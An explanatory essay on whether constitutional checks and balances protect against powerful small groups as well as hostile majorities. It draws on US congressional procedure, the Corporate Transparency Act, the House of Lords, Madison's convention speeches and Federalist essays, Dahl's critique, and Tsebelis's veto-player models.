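# Do Constitutional Checks and Balances Guard Against Powerful Small Groups as Well as Against Majorities?

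## What are checks and balances, and which dangers could they guard against?

Checks and balances are arrangements that let one part of a government stop, delay or review what another part does. A president can refuse to sign a bill, an upper chamber can send one back, and a court can strike down a law that breaches the constitution. Democracies differ a good deal in which of these they use, but people everywhere defend them on much the same grounds, that they prevent tyranny and protect minorities. It is hard to say whether they guard against a small, powerful group as well as against a hostile majority, partly because of the word "minority".

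A rule that lets a few people block what many people want can protect very different minorities. A religious sect whose neighbours want to drive it out of town could use the rule to stop a ban on its worship. A cartel of twenty landowners who hold most of a country's farmland could use it to stop a land reform. Both groups are minorities that can lose a vote, so it is true in both cases that the rule "protects minorities", but that description doesn't distinguish vulnerable groups from powerful ones.

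Lisa Miller, a political scientist at Rutgers University, notes in Boston Review (2025) that the richest one percent are also a political minority. She argues that powerful minorities get to use the points where a bill can be blocked far more than vulnerable ones do. People dispute that empirical claim, but the distinction is useful whether or not she is right. A vulnerable minority is a group that others can outvote and that has no other way to defend itself. A powerful minority is a small group whose wealth, organisation, office or technology gives it influence beyond its numbers.

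Some groups are hard to classify as either powerful or vulnerable. A prosperous trading community may influence ministers for decades and still be helpless when a mob attacks it. In the segregated United States, white Southerners were a minority nationally but held power in their own states, so a rule that protected them from the national majority also protected their oppression of their Black neighbours.

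### The basic terms

Separation of powers means giving lawmaking, executive and judicial power to different bodies. With separation alone, a legislature, a president and a court could each be supreme in its own field and have no power over the others. Checks give one body some power over another. A president's veto, for instance, gives the executive a share of lawmaking power.

Under bicameralism, a legislature has two chambers, and both must normally agree to a law. Each chamber is a veto point, a stage at which somebody can stop a proposal. In formal models of vetoes, political scientists call a person or body whose agreement is needed a veto player. When somebody stops a proposal, the status quo, meaning the existing policy, stays in force.

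A supermajority rule requires more than half the votes, such as three fifths or two thirds. In 1966 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against discrimination in the sale and rental of housing. In the Senate, 54 members voted to end debate on the bill and 42 voted to continue it. The bill failed because the rule then required two thirds to end debate.

Miller (2026), in *Changing the Rules of the Game Requires Defending Government*, distinguishes several ideas that American schoolbooks tend to conflate. Checks and balances are the broadest. Separating powers is one way of providing them, and having a president is one way of separating powers. Electoral commissions, central banks and civil society can also be checks. Miller would extend the term to public action, such as labour law, against private power. That is wider than the ordinary sense, in which both the checker and the checked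 are parts of government.

### One American bill and the people who could stop it

The Corporate Transparency Act is a useful example because it met nearly every obstacle in the American system. It requires companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) which individuals own or control them. Congress was targeting anonymous shell companies, which criminals use to launder money and evade tax. It passed the act as part of the defence bill for 2021, and a measure inside such a large and popular bill can get past opponents who might have blocked it as a separate bill.

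The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that a bill usually goes first to a committee. The committee receives far more bills than it could handle, and its chair picks the few that will get a hearing or a vote. If the chair does nothing, the bill usually dies, and the chair need not explain why. Boston Review reports that under 5 percent of bills have become law since the Second World War, though many of the bills counted were gestures that their sponsors never expected to pass.

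A bill that the committee approves still needs time on the floor. In the House, the leaders of the majority party largely decide which bills get it, often through the Rules Committee, where their party outnumbers the opposition nine to four. They can also use a fast procedure with 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, but then two thirds of those voting must agree. Many bills that committees approve never reach the floor, so a bill can fail without a vote even if a majority of the House supports it.

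Senate leaders have less control and individual senators have more. One senator can delay business by refusing the unanimous consent that the chamber relies on. A larger group can filibuster, which means using or threatening endless debate to prevent a final vote. To end debate, sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate waits two days of session, and then three fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, must vote for it. After up to 30 more hours of consideration, the Senate holds the final vote on the bill, which needs a simple majority to pass.

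The filibuster lets 41 senators stop most bills. The Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009. Greene (2026) explains in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that they will still need Republican votes for most legislation. Budget measures and nominations need only a simple majority. Unlike the two chambers or the president's veto, the filibuster rests on the Senate's own rules, which a simple majority of senators can in effect override. Democrats are divided over whether to do so.

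Both chambers must then agree to identical text. Often one chamber accepts the other's version. Otherwise, they trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to find a compromise, and either chamber can stop the bill by rejecting the revised text.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned and cannot receive it back. In that case the bill dies, and Congress cannot override this "pocket veto". Congress can override an ordinary veto with two thirds of those voting in each chamber, so the president needs just over a third of the votes in one chamber to sustain it. If all 100 senators vote, 34 are enough. Sollenberger (2004), in *Presidential Vetoes, 1789-Present*, counted 1,484 ordinary vetoes up to early 2004, of which Congress overrode 106, or about 7 percent. Those figures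 understate the president's power, since members of Congress often change a bill beforehand to avoid a veto.

The defence bill was one of the exceptions. President Trump vetoed it on December 23, 2020. Axios' *Congress overrides Trump's veto of defense spending bill* (2021) reported that he objected because lawmakers had not repealed legal protections for social media companies. He also opposed renaming military bases that honoured Confederate leaders. Neither objection concerned shell companies. The House voted 322 to 87 to override the veto, and the Senate followed by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day, according to Defense One's *Senate Joins House in Overriding Trump’s NDAA Veto* (2021). It was the first override of Trump's presidency.

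A check can also hurt a small group when it works as the rules provide. A bill to give the Miccosukee Tribe in Florida more control over part of the Everglades passed both chambers unanimously, but Trump vetoed it in December 2025. In his veto message, quoted by Newsday, he accused the tribe of having "actively sought to obstruct reasonable immigration policies". In January 2026 the House voted 236 to 188 to override, according to CBS News' *House fails to override Trump's vetoes of 2 bills that passed unanimously*. That was 47 votes short of the required two thirds of those voting.

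### After enactment

Courts can still strike down a law that has passed all these checks, if somebody sues. In late 2024 and early 2025, two federal trial courts issued orders that disrupted the Corporate Transparency Act nationwide. The Supreme Court suspended one order in January 2025, and the court that issued the other suspended it the following month. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes these events.

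In a separate case, a trial court in Alabama held that Congress had no power to pass the act. The Eleventh Circuit, an appeals court, reversed that ruling in December 2025 and lifted an order that had shielded members of a small-business association, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025). The challengers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and their petition was still pending in August 2026.

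By then the ruling mattered much less than it might have, because in March 2025 the Treasury had announced that it would stop enforcing the act against American companies and citizens, and FinCEN had issued an interim rule exempting them. According to *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act* (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025), this reduced the number of businesses that had to report from tens of millions to a few thousand, all foreign. The Eleventh Circuit ruled on the statute as Congress wrote it and left the exemption alone. On August 11, 2026, FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already submitted.

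The Treasury's stated reasons were that most of the companies concerned were small businesses and that their reports would not be very useful against crime. Congress had found the opposite when it passed the act. Whichever was right, the act passed both chambers and survived a veto and an appeal, and then the department in charge of applying it issued a rule that removed most of its reach.

### Checks without a president

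A country can have checks and balances without a president. In Britain, the prime minister and cabinet hold office because a majority in the elected House of Commons supports them, so the executive and that majority are nearly the same people. They still face checks, including the upper chamber.

The unelected House of Lords could once veto bills. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, traces the end of that power to 1909, when the Lords blocked a government budget. The Parliament Act of 1911 replaced the veto with a power to delay most bills for up to two years, which a second act cut to one year in 1949. Bills on taxing and spending must become law within a month of reaching the Lords. According to the UK Parliament, the 1911 act kept one full veto, over any bill to extend the life of a Parliament.

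Delay alone can matter a great deal. The Commons twice backed a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales seek help to die, by majorities of 55 and then 23. Members of the Lords kept debating it until the parliamentary session ended in the spring of 2026, and a British bill must pass both houses within one session. ABC News' *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (2026) reports that supporters hoped to use the Parliament Acts, which would let the bill become law without the Lords if the Commons passed it again and the Lords stalled again. But on September 11 the Commons itself voted the bill down, as PoliticsHome's *MPs Vote Down Assisted Dying Bill* (2026) reported. The bill would probably be law if the Lords had finished with it in the spring.

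### Three dangers

Checks and balances could guard against three different dangers, and an arrangement that helps with one may do nothing about another or make it worse.

One danger is that a majority oppresses a vulnerable minority. Across most of the segregated American South, white voters outnumbered Black voters, and the governments they elected kept Black citizens from voting and did little to stop lynching. This didn't require anyone to seize power or bribe officials, because officials were doing what most people who could vote wanted or at least put up with.

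Another danger is usurpation, in which officials take power that the constitution does not grant them. For example, a president whose term has ended might declare an emergency and stay in office. This harms the public as a whole, including many who voted for that president, more than any particular majority or minority. The veto that the House of Lords kept in 1911 guards against a similar danger in Parliament, that a Commons majority will vote to postpone its own next election.

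The remaining danger is capture, in which a powerful minority bends government decisions to its own advantage. It can do this by getting the government to act, as when an industry obtains a subsidy, or by keeping it from acting, which is harder to see. Miller's example of inaction, in Boston Review, is health insurance. For most of the twentieth century, the American Medical Association, the American Hospital Association and their allies looked for sympathetic lawmakers in either chamber, often on key committees, and repeated bills to widen coverage failed.

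Miller argues that other rich countries also have strong medical lobbies but fewer places to stop a bill. The argument is reasonable, though lobbyists do not explain the whole history. Some labour unions and leading Democrats helped defeat a plan in the 1970s because they thought it too weak. Some observers also doubt that the public liked the actual proposals as much as it liked the general idea.

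James Madison, a leading author of the US Constitution, used "faction" to mean any group, large or small, that acts against the rights of others or the common interest. A veto does not affect large and small factions equally, because it can block government action but cannot compel it. A veto can protect the sect by blocking the ban on its worship. It can also serve the landowners, who only need to prevent change. But Black Americans who wanted federal protection from lynching needed Congress to pass a law and officials to enforce it, and white Southerners in Congress had the means to block it.

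Courts can do a little more than veto, since a judge can sometimes order officials to do what a statute requires. But someone must first bring the case, and executive officials must then carry out the order.

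## What did the designers of divided government want it to prevent?

The people who designed checks and balances often recommended much the same device, but they disagreed about whom it should protect. Some wanted ordinary citizens to be able to stop the rich, and others wanted the reverse.

### Vetoes for the many and vetoes for the few

In the Roman Republic, officers called tribunes could veto the acts of other officials, which gave other citizens some defence against the nobles who governed. According to tradition, the plebeians, who were the great majority of citizens, won the right to have tribunes in 494 BC by leaving the city in protest until the patricians, the hereditary nobility, gave way. Only plebeians could hold the office, and a tribune could step in when a magistrate was about to punish a plebeian.

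One tribune could also veto another, though, so opponents of a popular measure needed only one of the ten on their side. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to take back public land that large holders occupied beyond a legal limit and distribute it to poor citizens. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill, so a power meant to protect the many served the large landholders. To get past the veto, Gracchus had to get the assembly to vote Octavius out of office, which was unprecedented. The bill then passed, but a group of senators and their followers killed Gracchus later that year.

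In 1787, Alexander Hamilton of New York told the Philadelphia Convention, where delegates drafted the US Constitution, that once Rome's tribunes had removed the boundary between patricians and plebeians, a distinction between rich and poor replaced it. Madison's *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* records the remark.

The French jurist Montesquieu worried instead that the majority would outvote the elite. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he described an idealised England in which people of high birth, wealth or honours had their own chamber. If they had only one vote each like everybody else, he argued, most decisions would go against them and they would have no reason to defend the country's liberty. A separate chamber let them block the people's representatives, who could also block them. Montesquieu compared this power to the veto of the Roman tribunes, who had used it on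 behalf of the common people.

He did see that a hereditary chamber might serve its own interests, so he would let the nobles reject tax bills but not write them. That would stop them from drafting a tax law in their own favour, but they could still reject any tax that fell on them.

John Adams, later the second US president, thought that a separate chamber for the rich would protect everyone else. His *Defence of the Constitutions of Government of the United States* (1787) argues that in a single assembly, the rich, the well-born and the able would soon have too much influence for "simple honesty and plain sense" to resist. Adams wanted to move the most prominent of them into a senate, where each would sit among equals and control few votes besides his own. He called this "an ostracism", after the Athenian practice of voting to banish a man who had become too powerful.

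Adams's plan might well have kept a rich man from leading the lower house, but it would also have put a group of rich men in a chamber that could reject any bill. Adams also assumed that a man's influence depends mostly on the seat he holds, but a rich man can pay for a newspaper or a friend's election without holding one.

### Madison's speech of June 26, 1787

The delegates to the Philadelphia Convention had to decide how long members of the second chamber, the future Senate, should serve, with proposals including six years and nine. James Madison favoured a long term, and in a speech on June 26, 1787, he justified it by listing the chamber's purposes. The speech survives in his own notes, and the order in which he discussed the dangers the chamber should guard against is informative.

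Madison began with the danger from rulers. He said that a people calmly planning a government would see that those in charge of the public happiness "might betray their trust". He thought the obvious precaution was to divide power between different bodies that could watch and check each other. Government departments already did this by passing business liable to abuse through separate hands.

Madison then turned to the people's own mistakes. He argued that voters might err because they lacked information, and so might representatives who served briefly and spent little of that time on public affairs. One branch of government therefore needed time to learn what the public interest required. Voters and a large assembly could also err from "fickleness and passion", so Madison wanted a small number of "enlightened citizens" who would stand firm against it.

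A people can hurt itself by acting hastily, without oppressing a minority and without anyone usurping power or capturing the government. This is the easiest danger to guard against, because it doesn't require a permanent veto. A power of delay like that of the House of Lords is enough to make the majority reconsider.

Madison turned only after this to a majority that deliberately pursues an unjust aim. He asked how to guard against "interested coalitions to oppress the minority". Every civilised country, he said, had creditors and debtors, farmers, merchants and manufacturers, and especially rich and poor. As the population grew, the poor might come to outnumber the comfortable, and equal voting rights would then give them power. Nobody in America had yet tried to redistribute land, but Madison saw signs of a "leveling spirit". He was probably thinking of Shays' Rebellion, in which indebted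 farmers in Massachusetts had closed courts and marched on an arsenal a few months earlier. He thought a Senate respected for its wisdom and virtue could use its influence on the side of justice.

Madison described property owners at greater length than any other minority. They are hard to classify because in 1787 they held most of the offices and could protect themselves, yet a large enough majority of the poor could in principle have outvoted them and taken their property. In this speech, Madison did not consider what would happen if property owners used the Senate to wrong the majority.

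Other delegates were blunter. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina proposed to pay senators nothing, so that only rich men would serve, because the Senate "was meant to represent the wealth of the Country". His motion lost six states to five. George Mason of Virginia said that one important purpose of the Senate was to secure property rights, and suggested requiring senators to own a certain amount of property. Hamilton replied to critics that the House of Representatives would guard the poorer citizens. Some delegates, then, still thought, like Montesquieu, in terms of a chamber for each class.

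Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts agreed with Madison that majorities generally violate justice when they have an interest in doing so. But he thought Americans had little such interest, since there was so much land still to settle. Roger Sherman of Connecticut was more worried about rulers. He said that making a bad government more permanent made it worse, and that frequent elections kept rulers honest. The convention rejected nine-year terms for senators by eight states to three and accepted six-year terms by seven to four.

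### "The minority of the opulent"

Robert Yates, a New York delegate who later opposed the Constitution, took his own notes of Madison's speech. In Yates's version, Madison said that landholders ought to have a share in the government and that the Senate should "protect the minority of the opulent against the majority". Writers who regard the Constitution as a device for protecting the rich often quote those words, which do not appear in Madison's own notes.

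Rogow's *The Federal Convention* (1955) compared Yates's and Madison's records of the convention. Yates tended to compress speeches and sometimes distorted them, and he left in early July. When his notes appeared in 1821, Madison called them a "very erroneous edition of the matter". But Yates probably wrote while people were speaking, whereas Madison must have written up his own speeches after each day's session. Madison also copied material from Yates into his own notes on more than fifty occasions. Hamilton's own notes for a speech on June 18 are closer to Yates's report of it than to Madison's.

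Some of Madison's other writing also fits Yates's notes. In 1788 he suggested that only people with a certain amount of property should vote for senators in Virginia, while more people could vote for the other house. Rogow concluded that Yates had exaggerated Madison's conservatism but that historians should still take his notes seriously.

Later research has made both records look less reliable. In the 1980s James Hutson, a historian at the Library of Congress, compared surviving manuscript pages with the printed version of Yates's notes. He found that Edmond-Charles Genet, a political enemy of Madison who had prepared the text, had cut and altered it. Mary Sarah Bilder's *Madison's Hand* (2015) showed how much Madison revised his notes in the years after the convention.

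The exact words "minority of the opulent" are therefore unreliable, but the argument hardly depends on them. In both versions Madison wants the Senate to restrain the poor, whom he expects to outnumber the rich. Madison himself also wrote down what Pinckney and Mason said about wealth.

### A bargain over votes, and the fear of an aristocracy

Madison wanted a Senate in which larger states had more votes. Weiner recounts in *James Madison and the Legitimacy of Majority Factions* (2013) that Madison called any basis for representation other than population "confessedly unjust". The small states would not accept proportional representation, and on July 16 the convention gave every state an equal vote in the Senate, by five states to four with Massachusetts divided.

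Two days before that vote, Madison had told the delegates that equal votes would let states with a minority of the people block what the majority wanted. Besides defending themselves with this veto, those states could use it to extort measures, by refusing to agree to something necessary until they got something else in return. They could also impose their wishes through powers that belonged to the Senate alone.

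Madison did not oppose such vetoes in principle. On June 30 he had said that a group in danger of attack ought to have a constitutional power of defence, an idea that John C. Calhoun, a defender of slavery, later developed into a theory of the "concurrent majority". But Madison thought the small states were in no such danger, because they had little in common apart from being small. The real division of interests, he said, was between the states that depended on slavery and those that did not. The obvious weakness of his principle is that slaveholders could also claim to be in danger of attack.

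After the convention, Madison had to defend the bargain. He, Hamilton and John Jay wrote *The Federalist*, a series of 85 essays, in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. Madison's *The Federalist* 62 (1788) presents equal state votes as a compromise and a "lesser evil". He saw some advantage in them, because a law would now need the agreement of a majority of the people and then of a majority of the states, which would help to stop improper laws. But he admitted that this complicated check could also do harm, and that a special defence for small states would make more sense if they had distinct interests at risk.

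The Anti-Federalists, who opposed ratification, feared that the Senate would become an aristocracy. State legislatures would choose senators for six-year terms but could not recall them. Senators would share in making treaties and appointments and would try impeachments. Mason, who had wanted senators to own property, refused to sign the Constitution partly because he thought these powers would let the Senate usurp whatever it pleased.

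The Philadelphia writer who called himself "Centinel", probably Samuel Bryan, predicted a "permanent aristocracy" in October 1787. He criticised Adams's theory of balance by name, but his objection applies to complicated governments in general. He argued that most people do not follow politics closely. They know whom to vote out if a single assembly governs badly, but if several bodies share power, they will disagree about which one is to blame, and the guilty may escape.

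Madison replied in *Federalist* 63 that the Senate could not take over the government on its own. It would first have to corrupt the state legislatures that chose its members, then the House of Representatives, and finally the people. This is a good answer to the fear of usurpation, but not to the fear that a few senators might quietly block action, since they could do that without corrupting the House or the people.

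### What the other essays were meant to prevent

*The Federalist* devotes more attention to usurpation than to capture. In *Federalist* 47, Madison defined tyranny as the gathering of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, "whether of one, a few, or many". *Federalist* 48 argues that the legislature is the branch most likely to gather these powers and that written limits alone will not stop it.

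Madison's *Federalist* 51 (1788) proposes giving the officials in each branch both the means and the motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. A president who wants to keep the powers of the office will defend it against Congress, which helps the public even if the president doesn't care about them. Because the legislature is the strongest branch, Madison would divide it into two chambers with as little connection as possible. Dividing power between the states and the national government provides what he called "a double security".

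Hamilton gave the president's veto a similar purpose in *Federalist* 73, defending it mainly as a way for the president to resist encroachment by Congress. He added that it would stop bad laws passed in haste or under the influence of a faction. He conceded that the veto could also stop good laws, but he thought legislatures passed too many laws, so anything that kept things as they were would probably do more good than harm.

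The case for vetoes depends heavily on that judgement about the status quo. The judgement was more plausible in the 1780s, when Madison and Hamilton were complaining about state legislatures that printed paper money and changed the law every year, though it was never plausible for people the status quo oppressed, such as the enslaved.

*The Federalist* 62 argues that with two chambers, any scheme of "usurpation or perfidy" would need both to take part, where the ambition or corruption of one would otherwise be enough. This gives some protection against capture as well as usurpation, since a group has to win over both chambers to pass a corrupt law, although it needs only one to block the repeal of an existing one.

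In the same essay, Madison argued that frequent changes in the law give "the sagacious, the enterprising and the moneyed few" an unfair advantage over everyone else. In his view, each new rule on trade or taxes benefits those who watch for changes and can work out the consequences, so that laws are made for the few rather than the many. He concluded that a stable Senate would help ordinary people. The reasoning holds for advantages gained from change, but stability also protects the few when they already profit from the existing rules.

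*Federalist* 63 returns to the people's own mistakes. Madison argued that the considered will of the community should win in the end, but that at particular moments people may call for measures they will later regret. He wanted the Senate to hold them back until they had calmed down. As Weiner points out, this implies that people do not normally call for such measures, and that a majority which persists should get its way.

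### How Federalist 10 deals with small factions

Madison's best-known answer to the danger of faction, in *Federalist* 10 (1787), does not depend on vetoes. By his definition, a faction can be a majority or a minority. Abolishing liberty would remove the causes of faction, but Madison argues that this would be worse than faction itself. Giving all citizens the same opinions and interests would also remove them, but he considers this impossible because people reason differently and own different amounts of property. He concludes that a constitution can only control the effects of faction.

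Madison then dealt with minority factions in two sentences. If a faction has less than a majority, "the republican principle" allows the majority to defeat it "by regular vote". The minority "may clog the administration, it may convulse the society", but it cannot carry out its violence under the forms of the Constitution. A majority faction can, because it wins the votes, so he treated it as the main problem and spent the rest of the essay on it.

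A majority faction can be restrained either by preventing most people from having the same unjust aim at the same time or by making it hard for them to act on it together. A small direct democracy can do neither, since its citizens all meet in one place and a majority will often share an interest. A large republic includes more groups, so fewer aims have majority support. Those who do share an unjust aim are spread over a wide territory and find it harder to realize how strong they are. They also trust each other less, and Madison thought this distrust would grow with the number of people whose help they needed.

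Elected representatives may help, because they may be wiser than the people who chose them. But Madison admitted that men of "sinister designs" might also win office by intrigue or corruption and then betray the voters. He expected this to happen less in a large republic, where each representative would need the votes of more people and voters would have more good candidates to choose from.

Madison's argument has held up best for religion. He expected that a sect might dominate one part of the country but that the variety of sects would protect the whole. The argument was much weaker for Black Americans, because white people in much of the country agreed to deny them the vote despite being divided by religion, region and occupation.

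*Federalist* 10 has larger gaps in its answer to small, powerful groups than in its answer to majorities. It relies on regular votes to defeat a minority, which works only if a vote takes place and a majority is enough to win it. Under the Constitution, a national majority also needed the approval of the Senate, where every state had equal votes. Only four months before *Federalist* 10 appeared, Madison had attacked equal votes because they let a minority block measures and extort concessions.

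It also matters if a minority can "clog the administration". Madison wrote as if the worst a faction could do was to impose something, which does require winning votes. But landowners resisting a land reform can get what they want just by clogging the administration.

If distrust grows with the number of people in a scheme, twenty rich men should work together more easily than two million farmers. Melancton Smith, an Anti-Federalist, made this point at the New York ratifying convention in June 1788. He thought that large districts would elect mostly rich and famous men, because "the great easily form associations" and people of middling means do so with difficulty. Madison hoped that large districts would make corruption harder, and they may, but Smith noticed that they also make organisation more valuable.

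### Was Madison trying to obstruct majorities?

The most influential modern criticism of these arguments is the political scientist Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), which sets out Madison's theory as a series of definitions and hypotheses. Madison's central hypothesis is that any individual or group will tyrannise over others unless something external restrains it. It follows that a majority and a minority will each tyrannise over the other if unchecked.

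Yet Dahl found acute fear of majority tyranny in the convention and in *The Federalist*, and little anxiety about minority tyranny. He also thought Madison's theory too vague to apply. In his reconstruction, tyranny means severely depriving someone of a natural right, but Madison's contemporaries did not agree on which rights were natural or how much deprivation was severe. Without that agreement, almost any minority that loses a vote can claim to be a victim of tyranny, as slaveholders could if they lost a vote on abolition.

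Dahl doubted that constitutional checks did much to prevent tyranny. He believed that no constitution could do so without the right social conditions. He suggested that "the constitution has remained because our society is essentially democratic" (quoted in Wikisum's notes on the book), and that Americans who credited the Constitution for their democracy had cause and effect the wrong way round. Those conditions included wide agreement on the rules of democratic politics, at least among politically active people, and many groups competing for influence. Krouse's *Polyarchy & Participation* (1982) explains that, for Dahl, elections do not produce majority rule in any strict sense, and a democracy differs from a dictatorship in that many minorities govern instead of one.

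This argument is persuasive about countries that have copied good constitutions and become dictatorships anyway, but it is less convincing about how a vulnerable minority stays safe. When Dahl was writing, most politically active white Southerners agreed that elections were valuable and that Black people should not vote in them. Critics whom Krouse discusses complained that Dahl had described rule by competing elites and called it democracy.

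George Carey, a conservative scholar, thought that Dahl and others had misread Madison. Carey's *Separation of Powers and the Madisonian Model* (1978) argued that Madison separated powers to prevent arbitrary government, not to thwart majorities or protect particular minorities. In *Madison's Theory of the Republic* (1995), Carey added that *Federalist* 10 relies on the size and variety of the country to block a majority, and on no institution except representation. *Federalist* 51 rejects the idea of giving some independent power the job of protecting minorities, because such a power might side with an unjust majority or turn against everybody.

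Weiner goes further and argues that Madison thought even an unjust majority had a right to rule if it persisted, because citizens had consented to majority rule as a way of making decisions. Weiner's main example is the Missouri Compromise of 1820, which Madison regarded as the work of a faction but accepted as legitimate.

Carey and Weiner are right that Madison treated oppression by rulers and oppression by majorities as separate problems, relying mostly on separated powers against the first and on a large, varied republic against the second. But he separated them less neatly than they suggest. On June 26 he argued that the Senate should help protect a minority from the majority. He also wanted Congress to have a veto over state laws, partly to stop states from oppressing "the weaker party", as Rogow notes. That veto would have let the national government check local majorities, and some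 vulnerable minorities have since badly needed such a check.

Dahl himself became more sympathetic. In *Reflections on A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1991), he admitted that he had mistaken a passage about constitutional conventions in *Federalist* 49 for one about elections. Dahl (2003) called Madison "our greatest political scientist", but added that the framers had worked in profound ignorance because they had no large modern democracy to learn from.

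Dahl's bigger change was to look at what Madison thought after 1788. According to Dahl's *James Madison* (2005), experience convinced Madison that the greatest threat in the American republic came from a minority, and that the majority would have to organise a party of its own to resist it. He also came to think that property would be safe if most citizens could own some, and insisted that majorities must be able to prevail.

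During the Revolutionary War, the government paid soldiers and suppliers in debt certificates, which many of them later sold to speculators for a fraction of their face value. In 1790 Hamilton, as Treasury secretary, proposed paying the current holders in full. Some speculators heard about the plan early and sent agents to buy more certificates before the news reached remote areas. Madison wanted to give part of the money to the original holders, but the House rejected his proposal 36 to 13. The speculators' gains were much like those Madison had predicted for the "moneyed few" in *Federalist* 62, which the new Constitution and its Senate were supposed to prevent. In 1791 he told Thomas Jefferson that speculators would become both the government's tool and its tyrant.

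A regular vote did not defeat this minority in 1790. Madison and Jefferson spent the next decade building an opposition party, which won the presidency and Congress in the elections of 1800. So voting could work against a powerful minority, much as *Federalist* 10 had promised, but only after years of organising. By then the speculators had been collecting interest for most of a decade.

Dahl still found faults in the later Madison's views. He argued that later experience contradicted Madison's belief that a larger country is less prone to faction. He also noted that Madison's idea of basic rights left out women, African Americans and American Indians, who together made up more than half of the adult population. Madison also supported the clause that counted three fifths of the enslaved population when dividing House seats among the states. This gave slaveholders extra seats for people who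 could not vote and whom the majority's "regular vote" therefore did not protect.

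## How does adding a veto change who gets their way?

Madison and his critics mostly argued about vetoes by naming the groups that might use them. Political scientists and economists have since built simple models of what changes when one more person has to agree.

### Four players on a line

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (George Tsebelis, 2000) compares political systems by how hard it is to change the status quo. A veto player can be one person, such as a president, or a body that votes, such as a legislative chamber or a party in a coalition government. In the simplest version of the theory, all possible policies lie on a line from 0 to 100. Each player has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and prefers policies nearer to that point.

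Suppose there are three veto players, at 55, 60 and 70, and the status quo is 20. The player at 55 is 35 away from the status quo, so it will accept anything between 20 and 90. The other two will also accept anything in that range, so all three can agree on a change. If the status quo is 65, they can't agree, because the player at 70 refuses any lower number and the players at 55 and 60 refuse any higher one. No status quo from 55 to 70 can be changed, because any move would take the policy further from at least one of them.

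Suppose a fourth veto player joins at 10. If the status quo is 20, the other three want to raise it and the new player wants to lower it, so 20 stays in force. But if the status quo is 65, the veto doesn't help the new player, because it wants to move the policy down towards 10 and the player at 70 will refuse. The table shows which policies all the players would prefer to various status quos.

| Status quo | Players at 55, 60 and 70 | The same three and a player at 10 |
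|---|---|---|
| 5 | anything above 5 | between 5 and 15 |
| 20 | between 20 and 90 | none |
| 50 | between 50 and 60 | none |
| 65 | none | none |
| 90 | between 50 and 90 | between 50 and 90 |

The new veto player gains most when the status quo is already close to what it wants. When the status quo is 5, it wants a small increase and can use its veto to block a larger one. When the policy is far above its ideal point, the player still depends on the others to lower it.

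The result is the same whether the player at 10 represents a cartel of landowners or a small sect, because the veto protects whoever likes the status quo. Tsebelis considers it a tautology that people who like the status quo will like stability, but is surprised by how often others overlook this.

The example covers only one issue, though. If there were several, the player at 10 might get the policy of 65 lowered by refusing to agree to something else the others needed. Madison feared that small states would use the Senate for this kind of extortion. The tactic works best for groups that can withstand a delay, and vulnerable groups often can't.

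### Why the number of vetoes can mislead

Giving a veto to a fifth player at 65 would change nothing, because the new player would also accept any change that the players at 60 and 70 both accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A constitution could add twenty veto players between 55 and 70 without making any policy harder to change, while a single one at 10 would make a great difference. The number of veto points is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to change the law, which also depends on how far apart the veto players are.

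In France, for example, the president's signature on government decrees is a formality when the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. When President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign some of its decrees. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

The player who writes the proposal also has an advantage. If the status quo is 50 and the original three players must agree, the player at 55 can propose 55 and get it. The player at 70 can get no more than about 60, because the player at 55 would rather keep 50 than accept anything higher. A player who has only a veto can only accept or reject what others propose. Tsebelis concludes that Congress has more influence over legislation than the president, since it decides what goes into a bill.

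The power to override a veto weakens it. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, models a president facing a legislature in which the median member, with equal numbers on either side, decides what passes. Suppose this member wants a policy of 60, the president wants 10 and the status quo is 20. The president would veto any increase, so a bill needs the vote of the member who would complete a two-thirds majority. If that member wants 45, the legislature can pass 60 and override the veto. If that member wants 30, the legislature can get only about 40, and if that member wants 15, it cannot raise the policy at all. These results assume that the legislature foresees a veto and writes its bill accordingly.

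There is some evidence that real governments behave as the theory predicts. In 1987 the Single European Act let ministers from the member states decide by qualified majority many questions that each government had in practice been able to veto. Tsebelis notes that hundreds of measures followed and that the single market was complete within five years. But the governments had given up their vetoes partly because they wanted that market, so the new voting rule was not the only cause.

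The American evidence is less clear. The political scientist David Mayhew found in 1991 that Congress passed about as many important laws when the two parties shared control of the government as when one party held the presidency and both chambers. Shared control should have reduced the number of laws by putting the veto players further apart. Tsebelis replies that the filibuster makes most major bills depend on some minority-party votes anyway. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the finding, and budget measures can avoid the filibuster.

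Tsebelis (2025) argues in *Changing the Rules*, using evidence from over 100 democracies, that constitutional amendments are rare and minor only where the rules for making them are strict, but that strict rules don't guarantee this.

### The case for requiring more than a majority

Tsebelis takes no general position on whether stability is good. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock tried to work out how much agreement a constitution should require. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine someone choosing a voting rule without knowing who will be on the winning side of later decisions. This person expects two kinds of cost, both of which depend on how many people must agree.

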